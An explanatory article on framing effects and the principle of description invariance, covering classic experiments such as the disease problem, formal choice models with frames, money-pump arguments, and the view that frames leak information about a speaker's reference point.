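# Description invariance, framing effects and welfare when choices depend on frames

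## What framing effects are and which principle they break

A framing effect is a change in what someone chooses caused by a change in how the options are presented, when the options themselves stay the same. The wording of a question or the order of a list can produce one. Psychologists study these effects to learn how people decide. They also matter to economists and philosophers, because standard theories of rational choice don't allow for them, and because judging what is good for a person by what the person chooses can give two conflicting answers.

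The best-known example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72% favoured A and 28% favoured B. A second group of 155 read the same story with the programmes worded differently. Under programme C, 400 people would die. Under programme D, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. In this group, 22% favoured C, the sure option, and 78% favoured D.

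Programmes A and C describe the same outcome, since 400 of the 600 people die if 200 live. B and D are also equivalent, and every programme leaves 200 survivors on average. Tversky and Kahneman therefore called the two problems "effectively identical". This assumes that "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200, with the other 400 dying. The problem's mention of an exact scientific estimate supports this reading but does not state it explicitly.

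Each student answered only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. But 72% took the sure programme under one wording and 22% under the other, so if the groups were alike, at least half of such students would change their choice with the wording. Kahneman and Tversky also reported in *Choices, Values, and Frames* that the effect survives when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. People were typically puzzled by their conflicting answers. After rereading the problems, they still wanted the sure thing in one version and the gamble in the other, but they also wanted to be consistent.

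### Preferences, choices and frames

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, distinguish a preference, which is a mental attitude that ranks the options, from a choice, which is behaviour. A choice function fully describes a person's choice behaviour by giving the one option the person takes from every set of options they might face.

Suppose someone offered an apple, a banana and a cherry picks the apple. Offered only two of the fruits at a time, they pick the apple over the banana, the apple over the cherry, and the banana over the cherry. One ranking (apple, then banana, then cherry) accounts for all four choices, because the person always takes the highest-ranked fruit available. If they instead took the cherry over the apple, no ranking would fit, because the apple would have to rank above the banana, the banana above the cherry, and the cherry above the apple.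 With three options there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible choice functions, and only six of them fit a ranking, one for each way of ordering the options. Assuming that a person chooses by a ranking therefore rules out three quarters of the possible choice functions.

Revealed preference infers what people prefer from what they choose. An observer who sees someone take x when y was also available concludes that the person prefers x to y. This inference is reliable only if the observer understands what the person was choosing between. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) imagine someone who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in an alphabetical pile and picks A. An observer concludes that this person thinks A is the better candidate, but the person never read the files and prefers whichever one is on top.

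The position in the pile is a frame as Salant and Rubinstein (2008) define the term in *(A, f)*. They replace the standard choice problem, a set A of options, with a pair (A, f). The frame f is information that an observer can see and that affects the choice even though it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. An extended choice function c then gives the option c(A, f) that the person takes from A when the frame is f. Tversky and Kahneman use "decision frame" for the chooser's own conception of the problem, which depends partly on the wording and partly on the chooser's habits. By contrast, Salant and Rubinstein's frame is outside the chooser's head, where an experimenter can change it. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, use an almost identical pair and call the second part an ancillary condition.

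In the disease problem, let A contain the sure programme and the gamble, let f be the wording about lives saved, and let g be the wording about deaths. A person who goes with the majority both times has c(A, f) = sure and c(A, g) = gamble. No single ranking can produce both choices, because the first needs the sure programme on top and the second needs the gamble on top. Two rankings, one for each frame, do fit, and much of Salant and Rubinstein's paper is about choosers of this kind.

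The observer needs to record the frame. Salant and Rubinstein describe a person who gives each product a fixed weight, multiplies it by the number of advertisements for that product, and chooses the product with the highest result. Any product can be chosen if it is advertised enough, so a record that omits the advertising shows every product being chosen some of the time and contains no information, even though the rule is simple. In their other example, a person ranks x above y above z, and chooses the best available option in a good mood and the worst in a bad one. Offered all three, this person chooses x or z but never y, so a ranking that explained these choices would have to put x or z above y. But the person chooses y over x in a bad mood and y over z in a good one, so no ranking fits a record that omits the moods.

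### Description invariance

People's choices in the disease problem break description invariance, the principle that preferences between options should not depend on how the options are described. The economist Kenneth Arrow called this principle extensionality, a term from logic. In *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, Arrow (1981) described it as an element of rationality "so elementary that we hardly notice it". In his example, a consumer's income and all prices double on the same day. The figures describing the budget all change, but the consumer can afford exactly the same goods, so economists confidently conclude that the consumer will buy the same things as before.

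Arrow then gave a case where the description did matter. One group of physicians saw the chances of surviving surgery and radiotherapy for certain cancers, during treatment and at later dates, and 84% preferred surgery. Another group saw the same information as chances of dying, and only 50% preferred it.

In Kahneman and Tversky's version of the principle, if people recognise two descriptions of a problem as equivalent when they see them together, they should have the same preference when they see them separately. This version is useful because the standard comes from the choosers themselves, so no outside expert has to impose it.

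Description invariance went unstated for so long mostly because the notation already assumed it. A set is defined by its members, so a choice function that takes only a set as input cannot record how the options were worded. Similarly, when a theory of risky choice represents a gamble as a list of outcomes with probabilities, the gamble described in lives saved and the gamble described in deaths are the same object, so they get the same preference. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman observed that theorists tacitly assume invariance when they characterise the options and do not list it among the axioms, and argued that no theory of rational choice can do without it. Writing a choice as c(A, f), where A is the set of options and f is their description, makes the assumption explicit. Description invariance says that c(A, f) = c(A, g) whenever f and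 g describe the same options. Stating it as an equation lets people test it and ask whether a sensible chooser has to satisfy it.

### Kinds of frame

The disease problem is the standard case of gain or loss wording, where the same outcomes are described as lives saved or as lives lost. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, call this risky choice framing and separate it from attribute framing, in which a single feature of one thing gets a positive or a negative label. Levin and Lauriola, in *A New Paradigm For Studying The Economic And Behavioral Consequences Of Framing*, recall the usual example, an earlier study in which people rated "80% lean" minced beef more favourably than "20% fat" minced beef and valued it at 8 cents more per pound. This example involves no gamble, so attitudes to risk cannot explain the effect.

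The order in which options are listed is also a frame, and elections provide unusually good evidence of its effect. In *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, Meredith and Salant (2012) found that candidates listed first in California city council and school board races win four to five percentage points more often than they would if order had no effect. In *Alphabet Soup*, Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard studied more than 29,000 Californian local elections between 1995 and 2021, with the order set at random, and found that candidates in every group they compared gained votes from being listed first. Framing effects therefore occur in real elections as well as when students fill in questionnaires about imaginary diseases.

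A default is the option a person ends up with by doing nothing. Salant and Rubinstein model its effect as a bonus added to the default's value, so the person switches only if another option is worth more than that total. Suppose two pension plans are worth 10 and 11 to an employee and the bonus is 2. If the first plan is the default, its total is 12 and the employee keeps it. If the second is the default, its total is 13 and the employee keeps that one. The choice depends on which plan the employer makes the default, although the employee values the second plan more in both cases.

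The last kind of frame is the anchor, a number that people have in mind when they value something. If shoppers who have just seen an arbitrary high number will pay more for a bottle of wine than shoppers who have just seen a low one, the number is the frame.

Only the wording and the labels break description invariance in the strict sense. A ballot describes each candidate in the same way wherever the name appears, and a default or an anchor need not change how the options are described. These frames break the broader requirement that the choice c(A, f) should not vary with the frame f. Theorists usually treat the two together because in both cases the same set of options can lead to different choices.

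### Noise and changed options

People also contradict themselves at random. Someone who is torn about the disease problem and picks the sure programme 70% of the time, whatever the wording, will give two different answers in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases if asked twice, with no framing effect. A framing effect shifts choices in one direction, whereas random switching moves about as many people from the sure programme to the gamble as the other way and leaves the total shares roughly unchanged. In the 1981 data, the share favouring the sure programme fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed, about ten times the standard error for groups of that size.

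Framing effects of a few points are harder to tell from noise, so it helps to question the same people under both frames. Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) questioned 102 participants in two sessions a week apart and measured how each participant's responses differed between the positive and negative versions. One person's switch is still weak evidence of a framing effect, because that person may have changed their mind during the week.

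A framing effect also requires that the options stay the same. In Salant and Rubinstein's example, a matchmaker must find a husband for a woman f among the men in A. The matchmaker's choice varies with f, as it should, because marrying a man to one woman is a different outcome from marrying him to another. Similarly, Bernheim and Rangel do not count hunger as an ancillary condition, so ordering a bigger lunch when hungry is not a framing effect.

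Sometimes an option changes while its name stays the same. Osborne and Rubinstein retell a story about a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon over steak, then switches to steak on hearing that the kitchen also serves snails and frog's legs. The diner dislikes both new dishes, but their presence on the menu suggests that the kitchen is good and the steak will be too, so "steak" is now a better option than before.

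Adding an option can also change choices, but this doesn't violate description invariance. In an online experiment by the same authors, 52% of participants chose camera B over camera A. When the experiment added a third camera, worse than B on both listed features, B's share rose to 68%, though only 2% chose the third camera. Anyone who switched from A to B because of the third camera has no consistent ranking either, but the set of options changed, so this is a different kind of context effect.

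For a case with none of these complications, Osborne and Rubinstein offer roulette wheels:

| | $0 | $45 | $30 | −$10 | −$15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel A | 90% | 6% | 1% | – | 3% |
| Wheel B | 90% | 7% | – | 1% | 2% |

About 51% of some 4,000 participants chose A. The experimenters then split one colour on each wheel into two colours with the same prize, which left the probability of winning each prize unchanged. In the new layout the second wheel paid at least as much as the first on every colour, and 93% chose it. Because the prizes were amounts of money and the probabilities were percentages, it is very hard to argue that the wheels had changed.

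Most cases are less clear-cut. Treating the two descriptions as two options would remove every reversal, but Bernheim and Rangel point out that if every feature of the situation counts as part of the option, each option appears in only one choice problem. No two choices can then conflict, and a person's choices offer no guidance about anything else.

Suppose someone chooses the sure programme when the wording is about lives saved and the gamble when it is about deaths, and that noise does not explain the reversal. The reversal may be a plain error, but it may also be a fair response to something the wording conveys, or a sign that the person cares about an outcome under one description and not under another. A health ministry that wants to act on people's own preferences cannot infer them from these choices, because the choices conflict. Deciding whether the person is incoherent does not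 settle what is good for them. A ministry could fully understand why the wording swayed people, find nothing foolish in it, and still not know which programme to fund.

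## Invariance as a requirement of reason

The simplest interpretation of a reversal in the disease problem is that the person has made an error. Tversky and Kahneman defended this interpretation in their 1986 article, arguing that a theorist would have to give up too much to treat such reversals as reasonable.

### Four principles in order

Expected utility theory ranks gambles by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability. Tversky and Kahneman identified four substantive principles behind the theory and ordered them by how hard they are to reject.

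Cancellation is the easiest of the four principles to reject. Under it, a chooser should ignore any state of the world in which the options have the same outcome. Someone who prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Oslo should also prefer a ticket that wins the Rome holiday if it rains tomorrow to a ticket that wins the Oslo holiday if it rains, because both tickets are worthless on a dry day. Transitivity is a little harder to reject. It requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C, but people prone to regret can violate it because they care how an option compares with the one they turned down. Under dominance, which is harder still to reject, a chooser should take one option over another if it does better in some state of the world and no worse in any other. Invariance is the hardest to reject, and all theorists accepted it.

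By 1986 theorists had already given up some axioms of expected utility theory. The economist Maurice Allais had produced counterexamples to cancellation in the 1950s, and Tversky and Kahneman reproduced the pattern with small stakes. Of 77 respondents, 78% preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. When both probabilities were divided by four, 58% of 81 respondents preferred a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. This switch violates expected utility theory, under which dividing both probabilities by the same number should not change the ranking. Many theorists thought the switch sensible and built theories without cancellation, while others dropped transitivity to account for regret.

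The reply was a third version of the same choice. In a two-stage game, the player has a 75% chance of leaving with nothing and a 25% chance of reaching a second stage. Before the game begins, the player must choose whether that second stage will offer a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. Since 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, this is still a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, but 74% took the $30, compared with 42% before. When the experimenters gave 72 physicians a parallel set of problems about tumour treatments, the share choosing the safer treatment rose from 32% to 68% between two versions with identical odds. A theory that drops cancellation can't explain these shifts, because it still treats the two versions as the same gamble and ranks the options the same way in both.

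To accommodate these answers, a theorist would have to drop invariance, which Tversky and Kahneman refused to do. They therefore concluded that "no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate". Part of their argument appeals to consensus, which is weaker evidence than it seems because theorists had assumed invariance without debating it. What happens to people who violate invariance is better evidence.

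### Lung cancer and a losing pair of bets

Arrow's figures on physicians come from a larger study by McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982), *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some respondents read how many patients out of 100 were alive at each stage, and others read how many had died.

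| Out of 100 patients | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Of the 247 respondents who read about survivors, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read about deaths. The gap of 26 percentage points is about seven times its standard error. Tversky and Kahneman report that the effect was no smaller among physicians or statistically trained business students than among clinic patients.

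Sensible people could give either answer, because surgery offers a better chance of living five years but carries a one-in-ten chance of dying almost at once. The study therefore shows that some respondents would have answered differently under the other wording, but not which answer was wrong.

In another of their experiments the mistake is easier to point to. They gave 150 people two decisions on the same page:

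- Decision 1: (A) a sure gain of $240, or (B) a 25% chance to gain $1,000 and a 75% chance to gain nothing.
- Decision 2: (C) a sure loss of $750, or (D) a 75% chance to lose $1,000 and a 25% chance to lose nothing.

In the first decision 84% took A, and in the second 87% took D. Adding each person's two choices together gives the following:

| Pair chosen | 25% chance | 75% chance | Share of respondents |
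|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | win $240 | lose $760 | 73% |
| B and C | win $250 | lose $750 | 3% |

Together, B and C offer the same chances as A and D, but every outcome is $10 better. When Kahneman and Tversky offered the combined gambles to 86 people, all of them chose the better one. The 73% is almost exactly 84% × 87%, the share we would expect if respondents answered each question without considering the other.

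The experimenters found the same pattern in a scaled-down version with real money. The roulette wheels described earlier also come from a pair of lotteries in the 1986 article, where 58% of 124 respondents took the worse lottery, although they knew that one in ten of them would play for real. Tversky and Kahneman didn't expect higher stakes to prevent this error. Incentives reduce careless mistakes by making people concentrate and think for longer, but they compared this error to an optical illusion, which a cash prize won't dispel unless the viewer may also use a ruler.

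### How the wording changes the choice

Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, and they make no claim that people should choose this way. It divides a choice into two phases. In the first, editing, the person sets the problem up in their head. They settle on a reference point from which to count gains and losses, drop whatever the options have in common, and throw out options that are visibly worse. In the second phase they value what remains. A gamble that pays x with probability p and y with probability q, and otherwise changes nothing, is worth

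π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y)

where v is the value of a gain or loss and π turns a stated probability into a decision weight. The value function v flattens out in both directions, so the step from $100 to $200 feels bigger than the step from $1,100 to $1,200, and likewise for losses. It is also steeper for losses than for gains.

To illustrate how this produces a reversal, let v be the square root of a gain and minus twice the square root of a loss, and let the decision weights equal the probabilities. In the disease problem, saving 200 people for sure is worth √200 ≈ 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth √600 ÷ 3 ≈ 8.2, so the sure programme is preferred. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the sure programme is worth −2√400 = −40 and the gamble is worth two-thirds of −2√600, about −32.7, so the gamble is preferred. The reversal is due entirely to the curvature of v, and the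 factor of two for losses does not affect it.

The same function correctly predicts the direction of the framing effect for lung cancer. Radiation's advantage during treatment is 100 survivors against 90, which is worth only about 0.5 because the curve for gains is flat there. Stated as deaths, the advantage is 0 against 10, which is worth about 6.3 because the curve for losses is steepest there. Surgery's advantage after five years is worth roughly the same under both wordings, 1.1 for survivors and 1.4 for deaths.

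Changing the reference point can change people's choices even without emotive words about death. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to imagine being $300 richer and then to choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. Another group imagined being $500 richer and chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Both groups were therefore choosing between being $400 richer for sure and an even chance of being $300 or $500 richer. In the first group 72% chose the sure option, compared with 36% in the second.

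In the two-stage game, the violation of invariance arises in the editing phase. People ignore the first stage because it is the same whichever prize they choose, so the $30 looks certain. The weighting function π gives extra weight to certainty, which makes the $30 more attractive than when it is presented as a 25% chance.

If this account is right, it strengthens the case that the person is making an error. Their choice depends on where the wording happened to set the zero point, and nobody would offer that as a reason for preferring one cancer treatment to another.

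### Two ways to become invariant

Kahneman and Tversky could think of only two ways to guarantee invariance. One is to convert every description of a problem into one standard form before valuing the options. Business schools teach a version of this when they tell students to think in terms of total assets instead of gains and losses. Respondents who had combined the two decisions before choosing would have seen that A and D together are worse than B and C together.

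People do this kind of recoding effortlessly in perception and language. A white circle seen at an angle in dim light still looks white and circular, and listeners soon forget whether a sentence was active or passive. People don't do it for choices, and the advice to do so is hard to follow because a full recoding would combine every gamble a person currently faces. It is also unclear what the standard form should be. A health ministry could count all deaths, deaths from disease or only deaths from this disease. A patient who always converts deaths into survivors will be consistent, and so will one who always converts survivors into deaths, but they may well choose different treatments, and invariance doesn't determine which choice is right.

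The other way to guarantee invariance is to value outcomes and probabilities linearly. A change of reference point then shifts every option by the same amount and can't alter their order. In the disease problem, both programmes are worth 200 counted as lives saved and −400 counted as deaths, a shift of 600 for each. But this rule makes the two programmes equal, and it requires everyone to prefer an 85% chance of $1,000 to a sure $800, although most people choose the $800. Kahneman and Tversky saw some appeal in the linear rule for human lives but thought it clearly inadequate for money. It also can't be applied to outcomes that have no natural unit.

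They therefore called invariance "normatively essential, intuitively compelling, and psychologically unfeasible". An unattainable standard can still be right, but someone asked to go to this much trouble may fairly ask what they lose by not bothering.

### The trader who re-describes

One answer goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926. Armendt's *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (1993) recounts that Ramsey thought it absurd for a person's choice to depend on the form in which the options are offered, and added that a cunning bettor could then make the person lose whatever happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that Ramsey mentioned exploitation only in passing and that scholars still dispute what he meant it to show.

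If a single shopper valued lean-labelled and fat-labelled beef as differently as people in the minced-beef study did, a trader could sell the shopper a pound under the lean label, buy it back under the fat label and keep the 8-cent difference.

The argument requires only preferences, not prices. Suppose a shopper prefers beef to chicken when the label says "80% lean", and chicken to beef when it says "20% fat".

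1. The shopper owns a pound of beef. The trader labels it "20% fat" and offers chicken in exchange for the beef and 5 cents. The shopper pays.
2. The trader relabels the same beef "80% lean" and offers it back for the chicken and another 5 cents. The shopper pays again.
3. The shopper has the original beef and is 10 cents poorer, and the trader can start over.

This assumes that the shopper's preferences are strong enough to be worth 5 cents. Experiments that force a choice don't show this, since someone with no settled preference must also pick an option. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that invariance implicitly assumes a complete ranking of the options, which people often lack. An undecided shopper has no reason to pay for either swap.

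The trader can exploit the shopper only if the trader controls the descriptions and the shopper values the beef only under the label currently showing. A shopper who reads both labels and settles on one value for the meat is safe. But sellers often have this control. Kahneman and Tversky mention credit-card lobbyists who insisted that shops call any price difference a cash discount, never a card surcharge, because customers give up a discount more readily than they pay a surcharge.

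The shopper also has to know that the beef is the same. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* requires more generally that the victim know the whole set-up in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. A shopper who doesn't realise that 80% lean means 20% fat lacks knowledge, which is a different fault from irrationality. Fisher applies a similar test to description invariance, and concludes that many apparent framing effects may not violate it because people don't recognise the descriptions as equivalent.

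This narrows the argument to people who know that both labels describe the same piece of meat and still have opposite preferences under each. The students in the 1981 experiment don't qualify, since each saw only one wording. People who reread both versions of the disease problem and still wanted to keep both answers come closest. The paired gambles avoid the difficulty because respondents had all the numbers on the page, the descriptions didn't change, and they still chose a worse total without a trader misleading them.

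A shopper who foresees the three-step pump can refuse it without changing any preferences. They can work out that taking the chicken will lead to buying the beef back, so the first offer amounts to the same beef minus 10 cents. That is a bad deal under either label, so they decline. Gustafsson shows that foresight blocks the standard money pump in the same way, and he finds that pump unconvincing for this reason.

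His repair, which makes the victim pay at the start, also works with labels. The trader announces that the shopper will later be offered a free swap of beef for chicken, with the beef labelled "20% fat". Now, while the label still reads "80% lean", the trader offers to cancel that swap for 5 cents. The shopper correctly predicts that they will take the chicken under the fat label. They now prefer having beef and being 5 cents poorer to having chicken, so they pay, although they could have kept the beef for nothing by refusing both offers. Seeing the trick doesn't help, because it relies on the shopper accurately predicting their own behaviour.

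The remaining escape is to resolve at the outset to refuse both offers and then stick to it. Gustafsson rejects this on the principle that what is rational at any point depends only on what the person can still reach from there. But even if the resolution is legitimate, it concedes most of what defenders of invariance want. The resolute shopper turns down the chicken under the fat label despite still preferring it, and so keeps the beef under both labels. Ivanković (2022) makes a related point in a review of *Frame It Again*, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez's defence of some frame-dependent preferences. The review argues that such preferences would expose people to these loops only if they moved people to act and could be reversed.

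Another objection is that paying in advance can be prudent. Someone who expects to want a cigarette after dinner may pay a friend to hide the packet without being incoherent. Armendt distinguishes changing one's mind from "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving the same thing two different evaluations at the same time. The smoker expects a change of mind, whereas a shopper who has both labels in view and would still pay to swap in either direction has a divided mind.

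For Armendt, the divided mind is itself the flaw, and the lost money only illustrates it. The flaw may be small, and other considerations may outweigh it. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, also locate the fault in the chooser. They model someone who considers a series of background propositions on the way to a decision, and they trace framing effects to violations of rationality in that person's initial dispositions, without involving a trader. On this view, the money pump can't persuade someone who doubts that a divided mind is a fault. Armendt himself remarks that it is hard to find a more fundamental principle from which to argue the point. The charge of a divided mind also assumes that the person is evaluating only one thing, since someone who sells one good cheaply and buys a different one dearly may be getting something worth the extra money.

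### What people want on reflection

If no deeper principle supports invariance, it matters whether choosers accept it. The best evidence that they do comes from the paired gambles. Tversky and Kahneman report that people are very surprised to learn that their two choices, which each seemed reasonable, add up to a worse total, and nobody chose the worse total when they were shown the totals.

Kahneman and Tversky found a milder correction in a problem about a theatre ticket. Of 200 people who imagined losing a $10 ticket on the way in, 46% would buy another. Of 183 who imagined losing a $10 note instead, 88% would still buy a ticket. When people answered both questions, those who considered the lost cash first were more willing to replace the lost ticket, but considering the lost ticket first didn't change their answers about the cash. Comparing the two cases apparently let people see a lost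 ticket as lost money.

The disease problem gives less support. The people who reread both versions also wanted to be consistent, so by their own standard they had to drop one of their answers, but they couldn't work out which by reflecting. The argument also depends on people wanting consistency, and McKenzie and colleagues report that participants in recent studies often see nothing unreasonable in answering differently when the frame changes.

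## Frames as information

In one of those recent studies, McKenzie and colleagues described a patient whose doctor could say either that a new treatment cures 80% of patients or that it leaves 20% of them sick. Participants saw a pie chart of the results, so they could check that the two statements are equivalent. Just over half still thought it would be in the patient's interest to let the doctor's wording influence her. Some participants had first read an argument for description invariance, some an argument against it and some both, but the arguments made no significant difference.

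Patients who respond differently to logically equivalent descriptions of a treatment may be right to do so. A doctor who has seen the treatment outperform the old one is more likely to talk about cures, and a doctor whom it has disappointed is more likely to mention the patients who stayed sick. The patient doesn't know how the old treatment performed, but the doctor's choice of words is a clue. The psychologists Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson introduced this idea in 2003, and McKenzie and Shlomi Sher built it into a general argument about framing effects. They use the term "information leakage" for what a listener can infer from a speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions.

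### Logical and informational equivalence

Two statements are logically equivalent if neither can be true without the other. "The treatment cures 80% of patients" and "the treatment leaves 20% of patients sick" are logically equivalent if every patient either recovers or stays sick. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, proposed a stricter test. Two frames are informationally equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used.

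In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie argue that experiments need the stricter test because an experimenter can't put a bare fact into someone's head. They accept that anyone who knows that 80% of patients recover also knows that 20% don't, so whatever follows from one fact follows from the other. But a participant learns that a speaker said "80% recover", and believes the figure because they trust the speaker. "The doctor said that 80% recover" and "the doctor said that 20% stay sick" are not equivalent, since one can easily be true without the other. Their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* compares the usual assumption to supposing that the experimenter had surgically implanted the frame in the participant's brain.

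They keep a weaker version of description invariance, which requires a chooser to treat two descriptions alike only if the descriptions are informationally equivalent. The equation c(A, f) = c(A, g) then applies only when f and g describe the same options and give the chooser the same evidence about them. Osborne and Rubinstein's diner, who switched to steak after hearing about the snails, was likewise responding to new evidence. If a frame does leak relevant information, a perfectly rational listener who knows how people talk will show a framing effect, because ignoring the wording would waste evidence.

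A patient who knows the exact cure rate can still learn from how the doctor describes it. An 80% cure rate is excellent for one disease and poor for another, and the patient's decision depends on what else is available. The doctor's words help with that comparison. This defence doesn't cover people who already know enough to make the comparison themselves. A shopper who has cooked with 80% lean beef for years, and knows what other beef is like, learns nothing from the word "lean" and has no good reason to pay 8 cents more because of it.

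### Half full and half empty

The argument needs only one regularity in how people speak. Let "A" and "B" be two logically equivalent descriptions, and let C be a background condition that matters to the listener, such as the new treatment being better than the old one. The choice of frame leaks information about C if speakers use "A" more often when C holds than when it doesn't:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

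It follows from Bayes' theorem that

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

so a listener should think C more likely after hearing "A" than after hearing "B". To see why, take the odds of C before anyone speaks. Hearing "A" multiplies those odds by P("A" | C) ÷ P("A" | not C), which is greater than 1. If "B" is the only alternative, speakers use it less often when C holds, so hearing "B" lowers the odds. The only listener who shouldn't update is one who was already certain.

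McKenzie and Nelson tested how speakers describe a 4-ounce cup filled to the 2-ounce line. The Joyful Public Speaking blog post *Is the glass half full or half empty?* (2018) reports that 88% of speakers described the cup as half full if it had previously been empty. If it had previously been full, only 31% did, and the other 69% described it as half empty.

As an illustration, suppose a listener thinks the cup was equally likely to have started empty or full, and that people speak as they did in this experiment. Out of 200 such cups, the listener should expect the following:

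| Speaker's words | Started empty | Started full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Half full" | 88 | 31 | 119 |
| "Half empty" | 12 | 69 | 81 |

Speakers call 119 of the cups half full, and 88 of those started empty, so a listener who hears "half full" should raise the probability that the cup started empty from 50% to 74%. Speakers call the other 81 half empty, and 69 of those started full, so hearing "half empty" should raise the probability that the cup started full from 50% to 85%. "Half empty" is the stronger clue because people usually describe how full a cup is, and describe how empty it is mainly when they have a reason to.

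The listener's starting belief also matters. Someone who is 90% sure that the cup started full, perhaps because a customer in a café is drinking from it, should raise the probability of an empty start from 10% to only 24% on hearing "half full". If the speaker tossed a coin to choose between the phrases, both would be equally common whatever the cup's history, and a listener who started at 50% should stay there.

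### Which words speakers choose

The cup's earlier level is a reference point against which the speaker judges the present level to be high or low. An expectation can also be a reference point. Sher and McKenzie gave participants a die to roll six times. Some got a die with five black sides and one white, and others got one with five white sides and one black. The experimenters had secretly weighted some of the dice so that the results would often differ from what the colours suggested. When black came up exactly three times, 83% of the participants whose die had one black side reported the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. The first group would have expected about one black and the second about five, so three was high only for the first group.

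Speakers also reveal their opinions through the frames they choose. In a 1989 study by Duchon and colleagues, people playing the part of supervisors gave a research team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie studied how speakers choose between such frames. Their participants read about a research team and then described it to a manager by completing sentences, one of which made them report either its successes or its failures. Some had read about admired researchers who took on very difficult projects, and others about an utterly incompetent team with the same success rate. Those who had read about the admired team were much more likely to report successes.

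An earlier level or expectation does not explain this result, because the strong team had better researchers but also harder projects. Sher and McKenzie conclude that speakers mention whatever stands out to them, so a positive label works as an implicit recommendation. A manager who gives more money to the team described as having "30 successes" may be following that recommendation.

### What listeners infer

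The inference can explain framing effects only if listeners make it. McKenzie and Nelson told participants that the amount of water in a glass had changed and that someone had then described the glass as half full or half empty. Participants were more likely to infer that the glass had been full when it was described as "half empty". As in the calculation above, they also drew a firmer conclusion from "half empty" than from "half full". In a medical version, participants were more likely to think the old treatment had a lower survival rate if they read that half of the patients survived the new one than if they read that half died.

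Asking people directly what they infer may prompt an inference they wouldn't otherwise make. To avoid this, Sher and McKenzie gave each participant two clear plastic cups, one full of water and one empty. Some participants were asked to pour water from one cup into the other and put "a half-empty cup" at the edge of the table, and others were asked for "a half-full cup". Both cups then held the same amount, so either would do. Participants who heard "half-empty" were more likely to choose the cup that had been full, and the same pattern appeared with cups a quarter and three-quarters full. In a follow-up questionnaire, participants showed no sign of having guessed the experiment's purpose.

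None of this shows that the inference changes what people value. Leong (2020), in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, reports an experiment that tests this directly. One group valued a basketball player who had either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots, and those who read "made" valued him more highly. A second group read the same labels and estimated a typical player's record. Those who read "made" tended to estimate a lower success rate, which makes the player in question look better by comparison. A third group read the full record, made 40% and missed 60%, along with one estimate from someone in the second group. Those who received an estimate from a "made" reader valued the player more highly than those who received one from a "missed" reader, and the gap was similar to the first group's.

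The inference can therefore produce the whole effect without the label. But it may not always be the cause, because "made" may also sound better than "missed", which is the older explanation of such effects. Leong and colleagues also found a much smaller effect among people who knew basketball well, as we would expect if people use the word mainly as a substitute for knowing what is typical.

McKenzie extended the idea to how people weigh evidence. With Mikkelsen, he asked participants to imagine that everyone has genotype A or B and personality type X or Y. "If someone has genotype A, they have personality X" is logically equivalent to "if someone has personality Y, they have genotype B", because each rules out only the combination of A with Y. Participants then heard about one person with A and X and another with B and Y. Most thought the person with the features mentioned in the hypothesis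 supported it more strongly, so their answers depended on which version they were testing.

Sher and McKenzie's explanation is that people tend to state such hypotheses in terms of rare events. Finding two rare features in one person is better evidence of a link than finding two common ones, which often occur together by chance. A listener who assumes the features in the hypothesis are the rare ones is therefore right to give them more weight. When the experimenters used real conditions and reminded participants which events were rare, the effect almost disappeared.

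### Defaults as advice

A default can leak information too, because someone has to choose it. Many more people are organ donors in countries where donation is the default than in countries where people must sign up. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) found that when donation was the default, people were more likely to think policymakers wanted them to donate. People also took the default for enrolment in a pension plan as implicit financial advice. Leong adds that policymakers who believe people ought to be donors are more likely to make donation the default, so the inference tends to be correct.

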